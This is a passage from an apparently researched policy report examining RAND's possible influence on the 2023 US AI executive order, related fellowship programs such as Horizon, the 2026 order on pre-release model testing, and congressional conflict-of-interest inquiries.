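The timing also limits what the comparison can show. Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when the draft was probably well advanced. If he was helping with it by then, he could have included ideas in his testimony that officials had already accepted. Matheny's April and June proposals are better evidence that RAND had the reporting idea early.

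### Other possible sources of the provisions

Several provisions built on earlier government policy. The rules on foreign cloud customers extended Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, before Matheny joined the Biden White House. The DNA framework was to build on existing government guidance, and the health department had first published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. RAND may have influenced how the 2023 order developed these policies, but the drafters could have taken the basic ideas from existing policy.

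AI companies had also accepted some of the ideas in July 2023, when leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing their models and protecting their weights. Sella Nevo, then director of RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that the order's provisions on securing weights were already in those commitments, which came months before his team published its report on the subject. He said that neither he nor his center was directly involved in the order or aware of it. But he thought their work might have indirectly influenced parts that did not deal with security. Those could include DNA screening, one of the center's subjects.

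Nevo's denial covers only RAND's Meselson Center. Two of his four co-authors on the weights report were Matheny and Alstott, whom Politico linked to the order. The companies' commitments also do not rule out RAND as an earlier source, because Matheny had called for security requirements against model theft in April, three months before those commitments.

Senators and other witnesses raised similar ideas at the hearing where Alstott testified. Before Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney described proposals to test new models before release and to track powerful chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that DNA synthesis companies would need to recognize dangerous sequences not yet on any list. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's CSET, thought that DNA screening probably deserved higher priority than limiting what chatbots could tell people about pathogens.

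Murdick had also promoted red-teaming at the House hearing where Matheny testified in June. COSSA's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Advancing AI*, a summary by an association of social science groups, describes testing by independent experts as one of the hearing's main recommendations. But Murdick's organization, CSET, and RAND's AI center both owe much to Matheny and Open Philanthropy, so their agreement could reflect a shared network. Romney and Allen are better evidence that the ideas had spread more widely.

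Officials may also have decided what they wanted and then asked RAND for help with the details. A policy adviser who wanted reports on the largest training runs would need someone to work out how to measure them and where to set the reporting threshold. Few people in government could do that in 2023, and Allen told the senators that the government had a "dramatic shortage" of AI talent when he and Alstott worked there. RAND could therefore have written substantial drafts without choosing the policy.

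That explanation fits the cloud and DNA provisions best, because the government already had policies on both. The case for RAND's influence is strongest for the reporting duty, because Matheny publicly proposed the legal authority, what companies should report and the training threshold four to six months before the signing. But others could have made the same proposal earlier or in private, and comparing public documents cannot show which version the drafters used.

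Dated drafts and the accompanying emails could show whether a White House official asked RAND for language on reporting or RAND sent the idea first. Most Biden White House records will become open to Freedom of Information Act requests in January 2030, though the former president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. Researchers can already ask the Commerce Department for its correspondence with RAND.

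### Former officials at RAND, not fellows in government

Politico connected two RAND people with the order, Matheny and Alstott, who had worked together in the Biden White House. They would have known how the White House prepares an executive order and which offices have to agree to it. Former colleagues could have called them for help, or the two could have sent proposals to people they already knew.

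No public account names a RAND fellow who had joined the government and worked on the order. The dates also make it unlikely that fellows played a large part from inside government. The fellowship was only months old, and a fellow who started in spring 2023 and stayed for the usual year would still have been at RAND in October.

Politico mentioned other RAND personnel without giving their positions, so fellows might have helped from RAND's side, but that would be ordinary research assistance. The order is therefore almost no evidence that the fellowship put people in government who then carried out a donor's agenda, although it is good evidence that RAND's leaders had access to the drafters.

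Senator Maggie Hassan, however, introduced Alstott at the September hearing as an expert for the National Science Foundation as well as a RAND scientist, so he already had a federal role six weeks before the order was signed. The order gave the foundation's director a part in making AI testing environments available. Nothing public shows that Alstott worked on the order in his federal role, but if he did, it would be a third kind of channel, in which one person advises from both inside and outside government.

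The White House also had its own AI staff, including Benjamin Buchanan, who had come from Georgetown. The Washington Examiner cautions that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean that CSET or its donors dictated their opinions. The same caution applies to RAND. Officials may listen to former colleagues because they share a view of the risks, and people who share a view often reach the same policy without instructions.

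### What happened to the proposals after January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. By then, Commerce had proposed a rule for regular reports on large models and clusters but had not finalized it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could use the same authority.

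The training threshold remains in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the phrase used in Biden's order. Matheny and Alstott had written only "operations" in their testimony. The shared wording suggests that California's drafters took the threshold from the order or from another text based on it.

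The Trump administration rejected most of Biden's AI policy but kept some support for DNA screening, the part closest to Alstott's last two recommendations. OSTP published the screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump told the office to revise or replace it, and his AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. The continued support probably has more to do with long-standing bipartisan concern about biological weapons than with RAND.

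The federal government took up testing before release again in 2026. *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in May the White House was considering a working group of officials and companies on how to evaluate advanced models before release. CAISI had just agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that developers should release models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug."

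President Trump canceled a signing ceremony on May 21 because he worried that the order could make the country lose its lead over China. He signed a version without a ceremony on June 2 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the signed version cut the government's review period from the proposed 90 days to 30.

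The new order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to a month before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the decision on which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes classified NSA benchmarks for testing them. Biden's order had used computing power to decide which models to cover. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), a legal news report, says the White House called Biden's approach "top-down" and its own a partnership with industry.

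In one respect, the 2026 order is closer to Alstott's third recommendation than the 2023 order was. Biden's order relied on companies to report their own test results, while Trump's lets the government examine a model itself before its public release. Alstott and Hassett had both compared AI testing to systems in which a regulator can refuse approval, but under the 2026 order companies can decline the examination and officials cannot hold a model back. The order expressly rules out licensing, preclearance or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

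Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." The order could be read as a revival of the 2023 agenda, and so of RAND's, but a more direct cause was the arrival of models that could find serious software flaws by themselves. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, on the legal news site Mondaq, attributes the change of policy to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it.

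RAND's earlier work may have helped make testing before release a familiar idea by the time officials wanted it, but the companies' commitments, the Senate hearings and three years of testing by government institutes also helped. No public record connects RAND with the drafting of the 2026 order in the way that Politico's report connected it with the 2023 order.

The 2026 order also moved responsibility away from the Commerce Department, where RAND said some of its alumni had worked. Commerce was in charge of reporting under Biden's order, but under the 2026 order it is only consulted on developing the classified tests, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Any RAND alumni still there would have less say over testing than under Biden's order.

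## Comparable programs: Horizon fellows and Georgetown's technology center

Open Philanthropy also paid to start two organizations whose people have worked on AI policy in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows and pays them while they work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny founded, employed Benjamin Buchanan before he became a White House adviser on AI. The public record of who went where and who paid is clearer for both organizations than for RAND's fellowship.

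### How Horizon selects, trains and pays its fellows

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, helped recruit CSET's staff in 2019. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many people knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. Few programs, he said, could train them (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023).

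Before Horizon existed as a separate nonprofit, Open Philanthropy (2022) tried out the idea by recommending $2,869,940 for a first group of 15 fellows. That is about $191,000 each, including grants to some host organizations and the cost of running the program. Three of the fellows went to federal agencies, two to the Senate, and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits, which did not include RAND.

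Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the money could have covered more than four years at that rate. Its other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Horizon says it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

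Applicants for Horizon's 2027 fellowship answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test, according to the announcement reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They need expertise in a technology but don't need policy experience. Each applies to work in the executive branch, in Congress or at a think tank, but junior fellows can only work at think tanks.

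Those selected train part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos for officials. They then decide which organizations to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but the hosts decide whom to take. Most fellows get more than one offer. Horizon starts paying a salary when the placement begins, and the host directs the work. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else, and a second term is possible.

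Horizon offers junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 toward benefits. In 2023 it paid most fellows $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said at the time that he did not want to pay so much that the program attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

A newer Horizon program seems to depart from that principle. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, so some of these fellows could earn more than the officials supervising them. The program places experienced people in executive branch offices that need immediate help with AI security, and prefers people who hold or have held a security clearance. Horizon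 designed its regular fellowship for people new to public service.

RAND is one of Horizon's hosts, so the two programs overlap. A Horizon fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government. Brian O'Neil, for example, was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*. A fellow could take the same path through RAND, and if RAND then counted them among its alumni in government, much of the credit would belong to Horizon, which had selected, trained and paid them.

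### Horizon's placement figures

Horizon has published several counts of its fellows, and Founders Pledge, also a RAND donor, published another.

| Date | Fellows | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 15 in the first group | None |
| Undated, probably before 2025 | More than 50 placed | All fellows placed; all who finished stayed in policy or public service |
| Early 2026 | More than 80 placed since 2022, with 35 more to come in 2026 | All fellows placed; "a large majority" of alumni stayed in policy and public service |
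| July 2026 | A community of more than 100 fellows and alumni | Nearly all fellows matched; over 90% of alumni moved to full-time policy or government jobs |

The undated count comes from Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which refers to Antony Blinken as secretary of state, an office he left in January 2025. The early 2026 figures come from *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

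The 90% figure includes alumni with policy jobs at think tanks, so it is not the share who entered government. Only a third of the first group of fellows worked in government during their initial placement. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* also lists RAND's graduate school among the places alumni have gone. Still, outsiders can check much of Horizon's claim person by person, unlike RAND's, because Horizon gives a percentage and publishes profiles of its fellows.

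A high rate could also mean that Horizon is good at choosing people who would have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, who all felt that the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence, and people are likely to speak well of a program that found them a job. A better test would compare the later careers of applicants whom Horizon narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. Horizon and RAND could both do this with their own application records.

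TechCongress, an older program that places technologists in congressional offices, is a rough comparison. It had placed 140 people by February 2026, and its founder, Travis Moore, said two thirds of its graduates had moved into public service or nonprofit work, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon's rate is higher, but the two programs define success differently, and Horizon tries to select people who want a long career in public service.

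### Politico's October 2023 report

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found more than a dozen AI fellows working in Congress, agencies and think tanks, whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had one who had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

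Politico had good evidence that fellows were close to the drafting of AI bills, but less evidence of what they contributed. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues." Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

The offices described more limited roles. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had since hired its fellow full-time, but an aide said the fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds research and chip manufacturing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. All of these offices had a reason to play down their fellows' influence when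 a reporter asked.

Victoria Houed, a former TechCongress fellow who worked in the House speaker's office, helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She told Roll Call that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas." Lars Erik Schonander, another former fellow, helped a Senate committee draft proposals to renew a program that funds research by small businesses.

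A fellow may have more influence on AI than on an older subject, because few congressional staff specialize in it. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). A sponsored fellow working full time on AI could easily know more about it than anyone else in the office. But a senior aide and the member must still agree before the fellow's idea can go into a bill.

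Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He also said Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even during the trial year.

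An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates the claim about screening. It said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. This suggests that an interest in catastrophic risks could have helped an applicant in 2022. It is weaker evidence about Horizon's later selection, because the wording was gone from Horizon's site by the time Politico looked.

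Later evidence about the fellows' politics gives some support to Horizon's account. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. But party balance only partly answers the critics, since members of both parties can worry about the same risks.

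Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the fellows would distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also expected licensing to protect large companies from smaller rivals. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most, because startups would usually build less dangerous systems. The fellows' effect on competition therefore depends on what a licensing law would cover, as well as who helped write it.

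Two of Politico's ethics critics wanted different remedies:

- Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He thought that paying fellows through Horizon could hide where the money came from.

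Horizon places AI and biotechnology specialists, and its main early funder has policy views on both subjects. Stretton's rule would therefore keep most Horizon fellows in Congress from working on what they know best. Skaggs's remedy would let them continue that work and leave the public to judge the arrangement.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) covers only federal agencies, but Politico and the Washington Examiner both said that it lets Horizon pay fellows in Congress.

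Politico also found a RAND proposal that reached Congress without going through a fellow. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He called it "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

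Later in 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licenses for companies working on advanced AI. Their staff could have seen Alstott's plan, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to require licenses. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow was a third possible source of the idea. The public record doesn't show which, if any, influenced the senators.

### Ben Buchanan's assignment from Georgetown to the White House

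Buchanan was a Georgetown professor and directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny brought him into the Biden White House on the IPA assignment that the Washington Examiner documented in April 2026. Georgetown paid him, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

The government therefore seems to have paid for Buchanan's work in the end, although the newspaper did not report the amounts. CSET got almost all of its money from Open Philanthropy, including $55 million around its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. If the government reimbursed Georgetown in full, donors' money could have covered his salary for at most a few weeks at a time. Horizon and its donors, by contrast, pay a fellow's salary throughout the placement.

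Buchanan became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and then the White House special adviser for AI, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the think tank CSIS. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the administration's limits on chip exports. The first major limits on sales of AI chips to China came in October 2022. By then Matheny was running RAND, so he was no longer Buchanan's superior.

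Critics see a conflict of interest in a White House official from a donor-funded center working on a policy that suited a company in which the donor had invested. Dustin Moskovitz funded CSET through Open Philanthropy and was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan, who came to the White House from CSET, then helped restrict chip exports, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

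The individual links are well documented, but they are weak evidence that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced Buchanan. Anthropic wrote its letter more than two years after the first controls. Many national security officials supported limits on China for military reasons and had no stake in an AI company. But Anthropic could benefit from controls that slow its Chinese competitors, whether or not it asked for them.

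The newspaper also says the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports." This seems to refer to the AI Diffusion Framework, not the China controls that began in 2022. Treating the two as one policy makes it harder to tell which decisions Buchanan influenced and which Anthropic wanted to keep.

Buchanan told the newspaper he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also said both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. After leaving office, he kept defending the chip policy on national security grounds. In *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, Combs (2025) quotes him as saying that computing power gave America and its allies a great advantage, so "we should be careful where we send this."

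Buchanan's answer and the critics' objection can both be right, because during his assignment the criminal conflict-of-interest law covered Georgetown's finances but not the investments of CSET's donors. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but Buchanan had left the White House by then.

Buchanan described his time in government as a leave from Georgetown, but he is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. He served in the White House for all four years of Biden's term, which is about the longest an IPA assignment can last. The published account does not make clear whether he was on loan from Georgetown the whole time.

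Hiring people this way is not unusual. In a law review article, Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call the practice "governing by assignment" and describe it as a response to the government's severe shortage of experts, especially in science and technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) names the IPA as one of three promising but limited ways to bring in outside AI specialists quickly, and lists RAND among the employers of such specialists.

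The shortage of experts gives Matheny an ordinary reason for choosing someone whose work he already knew. It also gives donors influence without asking officials for anything. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the country's early policy research on AI and security, so officials looking for experts were likely to find people it had funded.

### How the three arrangements differ

| | RAND's fellowship | Horizon's fellowship | Buchanan's assignment from Georgetown |
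|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sponsor pay during government service? | No; RAND pays for research before any government job | Yes, for the whole placement | Georgetown paid, and the government reimbursed it monthly |
| Who chooses the placement? | RAND places nobody; fellows find their own jobs | The fellow chooses whom to approach, and the host decides whether to make an offer | Matheny hired him for the White House |
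| Does the person return? | RAND does not require it | Horizon hopes fellows will stay in public service | Usually expected, but Buchanan moved to Johns Hopkins |
| What is public? | A list of institutions, without names or numbers | Fellows' profiles, many of their hosts and overall alumni figures | His government jobs at the time; the payment terms in 2026, through a records request |

The RAND column describes its fellowship, not overlapping jobs like Alstott's at the National Science Foundation.

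Horizon's model is better at getting people into government. A host gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary, which removes the most common reason to turn a fellow down. The host can also try the fellow out before offering a permanent job. Horizon's published profiles include a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls" and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who studied how such controls could reduce AI and biological risks. Both received offers to continue working in government.

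RAND's model is better suited than Horizon's to bringing a specific proposal into government. Horizon trains people in how policy works and says it takes no positions, so its fellows bring only the ideas they already had and work on what their host wants. One member of the first group helped run a federal program that distributed free Covid tests and masks. A RAND fellow who later joined BIS could arrive with a worked-out plan for the agency's rules and have former colleagues at RAND who knew the details.

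However, RAND has less control over whether such a plan reaches the government. A fellow may not find a federal job, may get one on an unrelated subject or may have changed their mind by then. RAND's leaders also had quicker ways to reach officials. Matheny told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls," according to the Washington Examiner. That same month, Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the Biden administration was reportedly about to tighten its limits on AI chips. Even if Matheny's claim is accurate, RAND could have influenced those rules by sending its research to officials, without placing anyone in government.

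The ethics question also depends on when the sponsor pays the fellow. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office relies on Horizon for a salary and perhaps for a second year's funding. This gives the fellow a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if Horizon never mentions policy. A former RAND fellow in a federal job receives a government salary and has no stipend to lose. Loyalty to former colleagues, the hope of returning to RAND and beliefs formed during the fellowship may still influence that person, and these are harder to limit with rules.

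Stretton's proposed ban would therefore affect Horizon fellows but not former RAND fellows, who no longer have an outside funder. Extending it to past funders would exclude much of the small group who know the subject, because Open Philanthropy has funded so much of the research. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has a simpler alternative. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he says he thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself."

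In RAND's case, disclosure would be more useful than a ban. Horizon's profiles let a reporter ask a senator's office about a particular fellow and bill, as Politico did in 2023, but reporters can't do the same for RAND's alumni because they are unnamed.

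## Press reports and congressional letters on conflicts of interest

RAND employees questioned the organization's ties to Open Philanthropy at an internal meeting in October 2023. Over the next year, members of Congress wrote to RAND and several federal agencies about outside influence on AI policy. They asked for records that could settle some open questions about RAND's role, but very few of those records have become public.

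| Date | Who raised it | Addressed to | What they wanted | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | RAND employees | RAND's leaders | To air worries about Open Philanthropy's money | RAND's position was that funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations |
| December 2023 | House Science Committee leaders | NIST | Openness and scientific quality in US AISI's research awards | NIST promised to respond |
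| July 2024 | Senator Ted Cruz | Four federal agencies | Details of borrowed staff and AI hires by July 15 | No published answer |
| September 2024 | Senator Ted Cruz | RAND | Names, meetings and documents by September 27 | No published answer |

### The complaint from RAND's staff

Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who revealed RAND's role in the executive order, obtained a recording of the October meeting. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Some employees feared that RAND had accepted Open Philanthropy's money and was helping effective altruists turn their ideas into policy.

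These employees knew RAND from the inside and had a reason to protect its reputation for independence. The recording is evidence that they were worried, but not that a donor had changed any research. It is unclear from the published interview how many employees shared the concern or whether any of them worked on AI.

Bordelon was more concerned about Matheny and Alstott's links to a movement with close ties to leading AI companies than about their move from the White House to a think tank that still advised it. He did not think that move was unusual. RAND replied that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence its recommendations. It accepted four more gifts from the foundation between April 2024 and May 2025.

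### The House letter to NIST

In mid-December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, to ask how the institute would choose and fund outside researchers. They also complained that some organizations made speculative claims about AI without evidence, kept their methods secret or avoided academic peer review.

The letter did not name RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that the letter linked to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example of the research the committee had in mind. DailyAI's headline therefore focuses more on RAND than the letter did, since the letter was about NIST's choice of partners in general.

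It is also unclear whether NIST planned to pay RAND. Politico's headline described a grant to a "tech-linked think tank", but DailyAI wrote only that the institute had reportedly engaged two groups and that RAND might be one of them.

NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a news story reposted by AIPressRoom. On December 19, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models. The letter may have encouraged this, but the executive order had already told NIST to develop testing guidelines, so the agency probably needed the advice anyway.

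No public record shows that RAND received the award. RAND's list of its larger funders in fiscal 2025 does not include NIST. NIST may have dropped the plan, made a smaller or earlier award, or never settled on RAND.

### Ted Cruz's letters to agencies and RAND

Cruz first asked about borrowed staff in general. On July 1, 2024, he wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, called the inquiry an investigation into salaries paid by technology companies.

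The White House announced in April 2024 that agencies had finished the tasks the order required within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. In the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Cruz suggested that agencies had used IPA assignments to fill the staffing gap. But the letter also listed simpler explanations, such as giving existing employees extra duties or pausing other projects.

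Cruz had a better case on transparency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2022 that the government's central personnel office did not know how often agencies used the IPA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Agencies did not have to report their assignments to that office, so Cruz could not look up the names in a central list.

The letter to Raimondo named Moskovitz but not RAND. Cruz, citing the New York Post, wrote that Moskovitz was using the IPA to pay fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Horizon pays its fellows during government service, so the accusation fits Horizon's program better than RAND's.

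Cruz asked Commerce to list everyone working there under the IPA and similar programs, with their duties and copies of their agreements. For ordinary AI hires, he asked for titles, offices and duties but not previous employers. A complete answer would have identified a researcher on loan from RAND, but not one who had resigned from RAND to join Commerce as a regular employee.

On September 13, Cruz wrote to Matheny. The Senate Commerce Committee published the letter, and the Benton Institute summarized its five requests. Cruz wanted RAND to:

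- explain its part in drafting the order;
- identify people who had worked on the order or advised officials about it, former federal employees RAND had hired since the signing, and people whom another organization had paid for work at RAND since January 2021;
- list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021;
- list its meetings with federal employees from June 1 to November 1, 2023;
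- hand over all documents and research it had given the federal government since January 20, 2021.

The list of meetings would have been the most useful item for reconstructing how RAND helped with the order. The demand for documents was far too broad for a two-week deadline. Federal agencies are RAND's main clients, so the demand would have covered several years of work on every subject, including classified studies.

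Cruz asked about people who had moved from government to RAND, not about RAND staff or fellows who had moved into government, so even a full reply would not have shown whether RAND's claims about its alumni were accurate.

Cruz wrote both sets of letters as the committee's senior minority member, who cannot issue a subpoena alone. Neither side appears to have published any reply from RAND. After Republicans won the Senate, he became chairman and had more power to demand records. He then questioned the Future of Privacy Forum about its support for the revoked order, as the committee announced in *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. There is no public sign that he renewed his demands to RAND.

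Fox News reported on Matheny himself in September 2025. In remarks that the press quoted after Biden left office, Matheny described work by contractors and think tank experts as another way to influence government. The remarks are good evidence that he saw outside research as a way to gain influence, as most think tank presidents would, but they do not show that he was pursuing a donor's goals. No official inquiry appears to have followed the Fox News report.

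### Investments and positions in AI companies

Critics say that RAND's donors could profit from the rules RAND helped write. The best-documented financial link is the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz moved to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million. He invested in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in total, according to the Washington Examiner.

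Moskovitz still held the shares when RAND helped with the order, so the later transfer does not rule out a conflict of interest during that period. But RAND's help could have made him money only if it changed the order in a way that raised Anthropic's value. The reporting duty applied only to models larger than any yet trained, so it would have fallen on Anthropic and its biggest rivals but not on most small companies. Anthropic might still have gained if the duty reassured customers, or if complying cost it less than its rivals.

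A rough calculation compares the six gifts under Open Philanthropy's AI program with the later value of the stake:

$$\frac{\$32.0\ \text{million in gifts}}{\$500\ \text{million stake}} = 6.4\%$$

The stake would have had to gain 6.4% in value from RAND's work to match the cost of the gifts, or more if it was worth less in 2023. The sums are therefore compatible with a profit motive but are not evidence of one. Moskovitz's foundation also spends heavily on global health and farm animal welfare, which have no obvious connection to Anthropic's share price.

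Moving the shares to a charity removed most of his personal interest in their value, but the charity will have more to spend if they rise. Organizations that hope for its grants, including RAND, could now benefit indirectly if Anthropic does well.

Matheny's tie to Anthropic was a more direct conflict than Moskovitz's investment. While RAND was helping with the order, he was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic described the members as financially disinterested, so he did not stand to profit from its shares, but he helped oversee a company that the reporting rules would cover.

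Cruz's September 2024 letter wrongly described Matheny as a current member of the trust, relying on an announcement from the previous year. VentureBeat had reported that his term would end on December 31, 2023, and Anthropic later confirmed that he stepped down that December to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny had, however, been a member while the White House was preparing the order.

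The letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because the foundation's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It did have personal ties to both companies through Holden Karnofsky, its former leader, who was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

Cruz's other example was Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, after it fired and then reinstated the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Her board seat linked the two organizations, but her part in that dispute is poor evidence that she was protecting OpenAI's business.

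### RAND's independence rules

RAND has responded to charges of donor influence by saying that its rules protect its findings. It promises research "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" regardless of the sponsor. Reports from its AI center also carry a statement that clients and donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Reviewers from outside the project team check each report before RAND publishes it.

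These rules cover researchers' conclusions, but donors can still influence which topics they study. The AI center starts much of its own research with donors' support, and Bordelon said Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming an area of focus. RAND's critics could therefore be right that the foundation changed the agenda even if, as RAND says, it never changed a finding.

RAND's biological research gives some support to its claim of independence, because RAND published a result that did not help the case that existing chatbots were dangerous. In its October 2023 report, which the House letter cited, RAND had warned that chatbots could help with planning a biological attack. In January 2024 it published a fuller experiment in which some teams planned attacks with a chatbot and the internet, and others with the internet alone. RAND found no statistically significant difference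 in how workable their plans were.

Peer review gives less protection when researchers advise officials privately. RAND has not said whether anyone outside the drafting group reviewed the text it sent to the White House. Alstott had also called his 2023 licensing plan "not a RAND report", which suggests it had not gone through the usual review process.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

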